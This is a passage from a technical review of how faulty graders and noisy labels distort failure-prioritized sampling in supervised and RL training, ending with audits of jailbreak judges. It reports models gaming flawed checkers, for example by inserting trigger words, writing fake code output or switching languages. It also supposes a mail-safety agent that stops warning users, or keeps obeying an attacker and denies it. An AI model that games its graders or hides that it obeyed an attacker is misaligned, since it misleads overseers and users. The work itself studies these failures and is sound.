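To try to fix Selective Backprop, they then ranked images by the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. Entropy doesn't depend on the label, so a wrong label can't raise it directly. With 50% random labels, this version needed half as many training examples as standard training to get within 20% of standard training's best error. But with 50% noise images it did slightly worse than the loss-based version, probably because a picture of pure noise leaves the model unsure whatever its label. A random label is like a wrong verdict on a sound scenario, and a noise image is more like a broken scenario. Ignoring the verdict when choosing scenarios therefore helps with wrong verdicts, but it may still prioritize broken scenarios.

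### Subtracting the loss that can't be removed

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, tested a harsher sampler that looks at a random batch of candidates and trains only on the tenth with the highest loss. After they had randomly changed 10% of the labels, the examples it selected were overwhelmingly mislabeled ones. Unlike many studies in this area, theirs compares final accuracy with uniform sampling on both clean and noisy labels:

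| Dataset | Highest loss | Uniform | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 36% | 80% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, 10% label noise | 16% | 78% | 82% |

The most informative results are from CIFAR-10, where selecting the examples with the highest losses beat uniform sampling when the labels were clean, but performance collapsed when a tenth of them were wrong. On CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, the sampler did badly even without added noise, so wrong labels explain only part of its poor performance.

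The last column is their remedy, RHO-LOSS, which ranks examples by reducible loss:

$$\text{reducible loss} = L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_{ho}].$$

Here x is the image and y is its label. The first term is the loss of the main model, which has been trained on the data $D_t$ so far. The second is the loss of a separate model trained only on a holdout set $D_{ho}$, which the main model never trains on.

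The formula comes from asking which example would most improve the main model's predictions on the holdout set. Training on each candidate to find out would be far too slow. By Bayes' rule, learning the label y raises the probability of the holdout labels by the same factor as learning the holdout labels raises the probability of y, so this factor can be computed from only two loss values for the candidate. Computing it exactly requires a model trained on both $D_t$ and the holdout set, but Mindermann and colleagues use a model trained only on the holdout set to save computation.

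In an example with invented numbers, an image that the main model has already learned has a loss of 0.1 under both the main and holdout models, so its reducible loss is 0. A difficult but correctly labeled image has a loss of 2.0 under the main model and 0.5 under the holdout model, so its reducible loss is 1.5. A frog mislabeled "truck" has a loss of 4.0 under the main model. The holdout model was trained on mostly correctly labeled frogs, so it gives the label a similarly low probability, with a loss of 4.2, and the reducible loss is −0.2. RHO-LOSS would therefore select the difficult image, whereas a sampler that ranks by loss would select the mislabeled frog.

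RHO-LOSS can work even with a weak holdout model. On Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million web images with many wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues used a holdout model with an accuracy of only 62%. RHO-LOSS still reached a final accuracy of 72%, compared with 70% for uniform sampling and 65% for the highest-loss sampler.

RHO-LOSS does need wrong labels to be unpredictable from the holdout set. If one faulty grader labels both the training and holdout sets and its errors follow a pattern, the holdout model will learn that pattern. Suppose a judge fails every run that mentions a reset link. The holdout model would learn to predict those failures and give them a low loss, so they would look learnable and RHO-LOSS would select them.

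Mindermann and colleagues also built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the classes supplied 80% of the data. RHO-LOSS picked the rare classes somewhat less often than uniform sampling did, because the holdout model had seen few examples of them. This makes sense if the goal is average accuracy, but a developer who cares about a rare and serious attack would want rare examples to be picked more often.

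### Repeating the examples a model got wrong

Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) is closer to replaying failed scenarios. It trains a model once, collects the training examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times.

A standard test for such methods is Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a model can score well on average by looking at the background and still fail on waterbirds over land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), worst-group accuracy was 71.0% with ordinary training and 86.6% with JTT, which shows that repeating failures can work when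 most of the labels are right.

With random label noise, the examples JTT's first model gets wrong are no longer mainly the neglected birds. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* shows that, on a synthetic dataset, JTT puts most of its extra weight on mislabeled points, which the second model then memorizes.

The paper's own method uses a second, much simpler network to set the weights. That network is trained to maximize the main model's weighted loss, but a penalty restricts it to weights that simple features can describe. It can therefore upweight a group such as waterbirds over land, but it can't single out randomly mislabeled images, because they have nothing simple in common. On the original Waterbirds labels, the method roughly matched JTT, at 86.3% or 86.4% depending on the penalty. It did clearly better than JTT when the researchers added random label noise to Waterbirds and to CelebA, a set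 of celebrity photographs.

The paper acknowledges that the protection fails if the simple network can separate the mislabeled points. The simple network then gives those points high weights, and the main model memorizes the noise. A bug confined to one risk category would probably cause this failure, because the category is a simple feature that all the wrong verdicts share. RHO-LOSS has a similar weakness, so both remedies are much better suited to scattered errors than to a category with a bad grader.

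### One group with wrong labels

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) ran the experiment most similar to training on a category with a bad grader. They tested group DRO, the method behind the exponential rule and Prompt-GDRO. In its simplest form, group DRO trains at each step on the group with the highest loss.

Their data had three groups, two with 450 examples and one with 100. Each example was a pair of random numbers, and the correct label depended on whether their sum was above zero. In one of the large groups, they flipped 20% of the training labels at random. They then trained a linear classifier, which draws a single straight boundary and so can't memorize individual flipped labels. The noisy group's loss therefore stayed above the other two groups' losses however long training ran, so group DRO trained only on the noisy group and never used the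 550 examples in the clean groups.

With group DRO, the worst group's test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the alternative that Piratla and colleagues proposed. The learned boundary also varied more between runs, with a variance of 1.88 compared with 0.32. In a similar test with handwritten digits and a deep network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for group DRO and 88.8% for the alternative. Neither test included ordinary training, so the results only compare group DRO with another weighting rule.

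The damage is fairly small for a sampler that ignored more than half of its data, probably in part because the correct rule was the same in all three groups. With 20% of labels flipped in both directions, Youden's index J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the noisy group's labels still favored the correct rule on average. Risk categories probably have less in common than these groups did. An agent that practices only on malicious requests may learn little about planted instructions, in which case neglecting the other categories would do more damage.

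The alternative, Common Gradient Descent, trains on the group whose update would most reduce the average loss over all groups. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of group i's loss. A small step that reduces group j's loss also reduces group i's loss if $g_i \cdot g_j$ is positive, and raises it if the product is negative. The method therefore favors the group j with the largest sum $\sum_i g_i \cdot g_j$. In practice it keeps a weight $\alpha_i$ for each group and updates it by

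$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \exp\Bigl(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_i \ell_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)\Bigr),$$

then rescales the weights to sum to one. Here $\ell_i$ is group i's loss, $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A group with a high loss no longer gets a high weight automatically, because its gradient also has to help the others.

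This would protect against a grader that trained the model to do the opposite of what the other categories train it to do, since the cosines would be negative. It offers no protection when categories are unrelated. If the gradients are at right angles, every cosine between different groups is zero, so only the group's own loss $\ell_i$ remains in the exponent and the rule reduces to group DRO, as Piratla and colleagues point out.

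They also tested both methods on existing benchmarks without adding noise. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training from 61.2% to 85.0% on Waterbirds and from 45.2% to 86.1% on CelebA. On WILDS, a collection of datasets with more realistic differences between groups, it did worse than ordinary training in four of five comparisons, mostly by margins within the variation between runs. So a high group loss can be a good guide to where a model needs work, but only when the loss comes from a problem that more training on that group can fix.

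### Noise spread evenly and noise in small groups

A recent study measures how quickly group DRO loses its advantage as labels get worse. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped every training label with the same probability and recorded worst-group accuracy. (The JTT figures come from an earlier paper that they cite.)

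| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

With two possible answers, 52.2% is about what guessing would achieve. The study doesn't report ordinary training under noise, so we can't tell from the table how much of the harm came from prioritizing and how much came from wrong labels, which would hurt any method. Results for POTER, the method Jo and colleagues propose, show that the noisy data still contained enough information for a much better result.

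Label noise spread evenly across a dataset can also affect some groups far more than others. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds over land and only 56 waterbirds over land. If groups are assigned using the noisy labels, flipping 10% of the labels moves about 350 landbirds into the "waterbird, land" group, where about 50 real waterbirds remain. Roughly 87% of that group is then mislabeled, although the overall error rate is 10%. For the same reason, most recorded failures are false once an agent rarely fails.

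POTER sets its weights without using the loss. It compares the training images with a small trusted set with clean labels, using optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to turn one distribution into another. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the cost of matching two images with the same label is the squared distance between their features. The calculation gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. The image's weight is proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A landbird labeled "waterbird" looks unlike the trusted waterbirds, so it gets a low weight even if its loss is large.

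The trusted set can be small. Without added noise, reducing it from 599 images to about 60 lowered POTER's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.9% to 89.8%. Clean data helped in a different way on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. AFR, a method that retrains a network's last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples, uses validation performance to set the strength of that weighting. Jo and colleagues explain that under label noise, this tuning led to nearly equal weights. At 30% noise, AFR's worst-group accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 50.1% for group DRO. AFR also balances toxic and harmless comments, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

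They then confined the noise to small groups. In Waterbirds, these were the two groups with mismatched backgrounds, which together have 240 of the 4,795 training images. Flipping 60% of their labels corrupts about 144 images, or 3% of the training set. KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by comparing each image with similar ones and then retrains the last layer, had a worst-group accuracy of 7.5%, compared with 68.9% when 30% of all labels were wrong. POTER reached 78.3% with the noise confined to the small groups.

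At a 60% flip rate, most labels in the two small groups are wrong, so a model that fits them learns to give the wrong answer there. This corresponds to a negative J. The average error rate is still only 3%, which would look harmless in most quality checks. Jo and colleagues didn't run group DRO in this test, so the small three-group experiment by Piratla and colleagues is the better match for a failure-prioritized sampler with one bad grader.

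### Fixed labels and graders that react

The selection effect should carry over to reinforcement learning because it doesn't depend on how the model learns from an example after the sampler picks it. Loss rises both when an example is difficult and when its label is wrong, so a sampler that uses only the loss can't distinguish the two cases. Sampling by observed failure rate has the same problem.

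Wrong labels may do quite different damage from false fails, though. A wrong label trains the model toward a specific wrong answer, and favoring high-loss examples can give that label more and more weight, because the loss has no upper limit. The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the label a probability of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. A failure rate can't go above 1, and GRPO gets no reward gradient from a scenario in which every run fails. Constant false fails would therefore probably do less damage to an agent than the collapses that Hu, Mindermann and their colleagues recorded suggest, and much of that damage would be wasted practice.

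The deep-network experiments can understate the problem for agents, because a large network can eventually memorize a wrong label, after which the loss falls and the sampler moves on. If a grader makes random errors, they vary from run to run, so the agent can't memorize them and its observed failure rate stays at or above the false-fail rate. In this respect the linear classifier is a better guide than the deep networks. Group DRO likewise never stopped training on its noisy group.

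In these experiments, researchers could also see the harm because they tested the finished models on labels without the added noise. A developer who evaluates an agent with the same grader that trained it does not have this check.

The largest difference from safety training is that the labels in these experiments don't change in response to the model. If someone has labeled a frog as a truck, the label stays wrong whatever the classifier predicts. A judge reads what the agent wrote, so the agent can affect how often the judge is wrong. In the mail scenario, for example, training taught the agent to stop warning users about attacks. An experiment with fixed labels can't show how often agents would learn such behavior.

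## Reinforcement-learning experiments with faulty rewards

Researchers have trained language models on math and coding problems with rewards they knew were sometimes wrong, to see how the models react to a grader's mistakes. These experiments cover only the reward half of the loop, because none of them trained the model more on the problems it failed most often.

### Random errors

The harm from random errors depends partly on how they are distributed within a group of runs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and the reward for each attempt was the fraction of the problem's three tests that the program passed. The researchers flipped some of the test results during training, then scored the models with accurate tests on 90 other problems.

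Qwen3 8B tolerated a lot of noise when all the results for a problem were flipped together. Its average score late in training was 0.890 without noise, stayed within 1 point of that at error rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The runs varied enough that the real drop at 20% could be almost 3 points. The best scores fell by 8 points at a 40% error rate and by 30 points at 50%.

Flipping results separately for each run did more damage. The table gives the best scores at a 10% error rate. Several of them come from only one or two training runs.

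| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a problem, together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results, for every run of a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All of one run's results | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

GRPO's comparison within each group explains part of this difference. Flipping a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

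$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At a 20% error rate, the average update therefore points in the right direction at 60% of its normal strength. Flipping each verdict separately can instead change which runs look best. Suppose all eight runs of a scenario are acceptable. Flipping their verdicts together gives eight fails and no gradient. Flipping them separately at a 10% rate produces at least one false fail in 57% of such groups, and a lone false fail gets an advantage of −2.65. Both kinds of noise raise the observed failure rate to 10%, so a failure-prioritized sampler would respond to both in the same way.

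Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. A real bug usually causes the same error every time, so their results provide little evidence about persistent errors.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python while varying the grader's Youden's index J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Accuracy reached 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most grading errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes. In theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but these runs stopped after two passes through the data.

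The theory may also explain why false passes did more harm here. In the theory, learning speed is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J = 0.3 and all errors are of one kind, a model that fails 80% of the time has a σ of 0.24 with false fails and 0.43 with false passes, so it learns 1.8 times as fast with false fails. At a 5% failure rate, it instead learns 3.7 times as fast with false passes. An agent that rarely fails would therefore be slowed more by false fails, which also attract the most extra training when failures are rare.

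False fails especially slow the final improvements. In Rad and colleagues' equation, where t is training time, the true failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t with random false fails and 1/t² without them. Cutting the rate by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as much training when there are random false fails, instead of about three times.

Some models tolerate much less noise than J predicts. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a math benchmark with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed budget, a penalty for drifting from the original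 model and no limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points.

Results from Qwen models also need some caution. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems, in which case almost any reward could look useful.

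### False passes that the model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested reward errors that depend on the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO with four runs per problem. An exact checker for these sums is easy to write, so they could add errors to it and still measure true accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems after 500 training steps.

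| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers that use a common math format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
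| *Before training* | 20.6 | 16.2 |

The last two rules differ by only one word, but the "Certainly" rule left the models partly trained, while the "python" rule destroyed their accuracy. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models put the word in front of an ordinary worked solution, which was often correct. Under the "python" rule, they wrote code they could not run and made up its output, so the rule rewarded a way of answering that almost never worked.

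Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the responses that contain a trigger t, and let $A^*(y_i)$ be the advantage that response $y_i$ would have under an exact checker. The conditional advantage is the average

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

It is positive if responses with the trigger are usually better than the others, and negative if they are usually worse. To see whether it predicts the result of training, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

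| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of responses before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The two phrases with negative values had almost the same conditional advantage, but the one that caused a collapse was twice as common at the start. When a harmful trigger is rare, the model can learn to solve the problems before it learns the trick, and the trigger then disappears. Each phrase had only one training run, so the boundary between the two outcomes is uncertain.

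The "python" rule also became much less harmful when it applied only some of the time. When it passed wrong answers 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the rule and learned almost as well as with an exact checker.

*Checking the Checkers* attributes the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. This explanation doesn't fit the definition, because conditional advantage uses the exact checker's rewards, which don't depend on how often the false pass works. A more likely explanation is the difference in average reward, although Egashira and colleagues did not test it. If "python" responses are always wrong and the rule passes them with probability p, their average reward is p, while the average reward for ordinary reasoning is its accuracy. At p = 1, ordinary reasoning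 can never get a higher reward. At p = 0.5, "python" responses get more reward at first, but ordinary reasoning overtakes them if its accuracy passes 50% before they spread. At p = 0.8, its accuracy has to pass 80%, which is close to Qwen's best accuracy.

The model can also recover from a trick that works only some of the time. Among responses that contain the word, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns p on average, so J is 1 − p. At p = 1, if every run in a group uses the trick, all the rewards are identical and there is no gradient to push the model back toward correct answers. A judge that an agent can fool every time is therefore much more dangerous than one it can fool half the time.

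A reward with fewer errors at the start of training doesn't guarantee a better result either. Egashira and colleagues took a rule that accepted near misses above and below the right answer and restricted it to one side, so it accepted fewer wrong answers. The trained models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The same bug can also affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so that rule did not harm it. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss rule, while the two base models had only stopped improving. The main results held across three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

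Under the near-miss rule, the checker was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so a failure-prioritized sampler would have been drawing other problems by then.

### False fails that the model can avoid

Models often recovered from false fails by changing how they answered. In the most extreme case, Egashira and colleagues rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, so J was close to 0 and the theory of random errors would predict little learning. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the detector, and both then learned to do the sums.

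Measured by accuracy, this would count as a success, even though an English-speaking user would not want answers in Chinese. Similarly, when the agent in the mail scenario stops warning users about attacks, its safety score rises but its replies become less useful. Failure-prioritized sampling would probably speed up this kind of learning by giving the model more practice.

Two bugs can also interact in ways that are hard to predict. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the false pass for "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped writing the trigger word. Its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

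### Errors in real test suites and judges

Grader errors that researchers design may be easier to exploit than errors that occur naturally. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors already present in a test suite. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps with one of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang used five random seeds for each reward and preregistered the main hypothesis and the method for testing it.

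Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. Zhang then used the larger set of tests to score both versions on new problems. Models trained on the original tests did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. This was within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had chosen beforehand. The false passes therefore made training look more successful without measurably harming what the model learned, at least for a small model and a short run.

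The model also didn't learn to produce more false passes. They made up 14.5% of passing runs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and extending training to 800 steps didn't increase their share. Untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. When right and wrong programs in a group both passed, they earned the same reward, so GRPO didn't favor the wrong ones. In 11.9% of groups with at least one pass, every pass was false and the wrong programs got all the positive advantage. The model doesn't seem to have learned a general trick even from these groups. A program that gets past three weak tests on one problem usually doesn't work on the next, whereas the word "python" works on every problem.

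The false passes were concentrated in particular problems, and Zhang could predict which ones. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang flagged problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. During training, 45.9% of passing runs on flagged problems were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. A failure-prioritized sampler would probably have given the flagged problems too little training, because false passes made them look easier. On new problems with the same weakness, models trained on the original tests ended 1.60 points behind. This was not one of the registered tests, and the result did not clearly replicate with two other models.

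The larger set of tests was faulty too. Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false passes from the main model and confirmed that the program was wrong in only 47.57% of them. The other cases included defective new tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention and programs that ran out of time or memory. Under earlier versions of the classification rules, the confirmed share was 68.84% and then 59.91%.

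Language-model judges gave more worrying results. Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it rose. Each result comes from a single run, so it is hard to say which of the judge's errors mattered. *Checking the Checkers* also lists training runs in which models found responses that a judge would accept for any problem, and the models' true accuracy then collapsed.

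### Active and inactive noisy labels

Sometimes the checker works correctly but compares the model's answer with a wrong label. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a label can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model produces that answer. The paper calls the label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't.

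If the correct answer to a problem is 12 but the label is a random string, every run fails and GRPO learns nothing from the problem. If the label is instead 15, and one run in eight makes the mistake that leads to 15, that run gets an advantage of +2.65, while any run that answers 12 gets a negative advantage.

Inactive labels can still reduce the gains from training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems and replaced some of the labels with strings that the model was unlikely to write. The model's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong, 38.7% when 30% were wrong and 36.1% when half were wrong. The researchers attribute the reduced gains to wasted attempts, since these labels don't push the model toward any particular mistake.

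Failure-prioritized sampling would keep selecting a problem with an inactive label because the model would keep failing it. It would select a problem with an active label until the model learned the wrong answer, and then the problem would look solved.

Extra sampling can also make a rare active label matter more. If the model produces the wrong answer in 1% of runs, five visits to the problem with eight runs each have a 33% chance of producing it at least once. A sampler that returned to the problem six times as often, for thirty visits, would raise that chance to 91% and give the model many more opportunities to learn the mistake.

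Correctly labeled problems can offset some of this harm. When half of the labels were wrong, Yang and colleagues found that true accuracy at first rose at a similar rate on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems, because the model was learning skills that helped with both. Later, progress on the incorrectly labeled problems fell behind. In their theoretical model, correct answers keep gaining on wrong labels early in training if the fraction of wrong labels, ρ, stays below

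$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}.$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems, and γ measures how much learning on the correctly labeled problems helps with the incorrectly labeled ones. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

The theorem uses the fraction of wrong labels in the dataset, but a sampler that replays failures changes how often the model trains on them. In the earlier example, 5% of scenarios were broken, and they supplied 51% of all failures once healthy scenarios failed only 5% of the time. If the broken scenarios had active wrong labels, replaying failures would raise the share of wrong labels in training from well below the one-third limit to well above it. Yang and colleagues did not test this case.

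### Hard problems and wrong verdicts

Failure-prioritized sampling is most likely to go wrong if graders make more mistakes on the problems that models find hard. Some evidence suggests that they do. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which *Checking the Checkers* summarizes, the verifier mentioned earlier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. It graded solutions without a reference answer, as safety judges often do.

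These error rates would have a large effect on sampling. Suppose an agent's true failure rate falls to 5% on both the hardest and the easiest problems, and the verifier never passes a failed attempt. The observed failure rate would then be 51.6% on the hardest problems and 5.6% on the easiest. Under the proportional rule, the hardest problems would get about nine times as much training as the easiest, even though the agent is equally good at both.

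Graders can also be worse in one subject than in another. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in math, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. A sampler that tracked math and science separately could treat the checkers' lower acceptance rate in science as a weakness in the model. In a separate comparison, general language models used as judges lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

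Difficulty estimates based on only a few runs are also unreliable. An agent that passes a scenario 10% of the time will fail all eight of eight runs 43% of the time, which makes the scenario look impossible or broken. With 32 runs, this happens only 3% of the time. Luck can also make ordinary scenarios look hard. If 100 scenarios each have a true failure rate of 20%, about six of them will fail at least half of their eight runs, and a sampler that replays failures would favor those six.

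Zhang had a similar difficulty when measuring how often tests accept wrong programs. On three problems, the 16 initial programs included no false passes, yet more than half of the passing runs during training were false. The untrained models had passed the original tests only once, once and four times on these problems, which is too few to estimate the share of false passes reliably. Even when all four passes are correct, the underlying share could still be as high as 60%.

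More runs reduce this uncertainty. A category with 800 runs and a 20% observed failure rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points if the runs are independent. But more runs can't correct a biased grader. If the grader wrongly fails 30% of acceptable runs, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated failure rate.

### The missing experiment

*Checking the Checkers*, which covers studies up to September 2026, found no training studies of faulty graders in agent tasks. Its evidence on agents comes from audits. Of the 46 training studies it reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

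A direct test would need agent scenarios whose true outcomes are easy to check. In the mail scenario, for example, the simulator could record everywhere the agent sends the reset link. Researchers could then add errors to the grader in one of ten risk categories and still have an exact record of what the agent did.

The experiment should also separate the grader's two jobs, setting sampling shares and assigning rewards. Researchers could give every category an equal share, base shares on accurate failure rates, or base them on faulty ones. They could run each method with an accurate reward and with a faulty one, for six combinations. Equal shares with a faulty reward would measure the damage that existing experiments study. Faulty shares with an accurate reward would measure the damage from practicing the wrong things. If combining faulty shares with a faulty reward did more damage than the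 two effects added together, the loop would be amplifying the bug.

Every version should have the same total number of runs, because much of the expected harm comes from taking practice away from other categories. The calculations and experiments so far suggest what four kinds of error would do when they affect both the shares and the reward:

| Error in one category | Expected sampling share | Expected harm |
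|---|---|---|
| Fails 30% of acceptable runs at random | Keeps rising | Other categories improve more slowly |
| Fails every run in 30% of scenarios | Keeps rising | The same, and many runs teach nothing |
| Fails runs that warn the user about an attack | Rises, then falls | The agent stops giving warnings |
| Passes runs that deny obeying the attacker | Falls | The agent keeps obeying and denies it |

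Researchers would need to track the true failure rate in every category throughout training, using new scenarios and the exact record. They would also need to measure behavior that the failure rate doesn't measure, such as how often the agent warns users.

The experiment is feasible on a small scale. Two of the six combinations use no faulty verdicts, so all four errors can share them, and the full test needs 18 versions. Using five random seeds per version, as in Zhang's study, would take 90 training runs. The total would be about 5,800 GPU-hours if each run took roughly 64, as Plesner and colleagues needed for short coding problems. Agent scenarios with many tool calls would need more compute, but a first test could use short scenarios.

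## Audits of safety judges and the direction of their errors

How far a faulty judge shifts training between risk categories depends on where it makes mistakes and in which direction. Researchers can measure both by having people label outputs the judge has already graded.

### Judges of jailbreak attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is a large audit of judges that decide whether an attack made a chat model produce harmful content. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four models ranging from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, both as written and through four attack methods. GCG adds an optimized string of characters to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE does the same using a judge's scores as feedback. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request, and Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions.

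People scored 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or above counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 themselves and hired labelers for the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

The researchers labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the recorded failures were false. (The paper swaps the two groups' percentages, judging by these counts and its remark that low scores were the most common.) StrongREJECT's false-fail rate is a different measure, the share of all harmless responses that it flags. Best-of-N makes so many attempts that even a judge with a low false-fail rate would produce many false fails.

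The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of the labeled responses. Half of these responses were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

It attributes the poor results to three differences between these responses and the ones developers use to validate judges. Attacks can distort the text (attack shift), each model has its own way of writing (model shift), and some subjects are harder to judge (data shift). These effects interact. On requests sent without an attack, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama-3.1-8B but reached 58% for Gemma-27B. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge scored a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of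 the time, depending on the attack.

The "coin flip" in the title partly reflects how the researchers chose the sample. StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in it, and judges tend to fail on the same responses. When all the other judges were wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. The same judges would do much better on an ordinary batch full of plain refusals. But a failure-prioritized sampler counts flagged responses, so it depends more on whether those flags are correct than on the judge's average accuracy.

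### Correcting the attack success rate

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one response to it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

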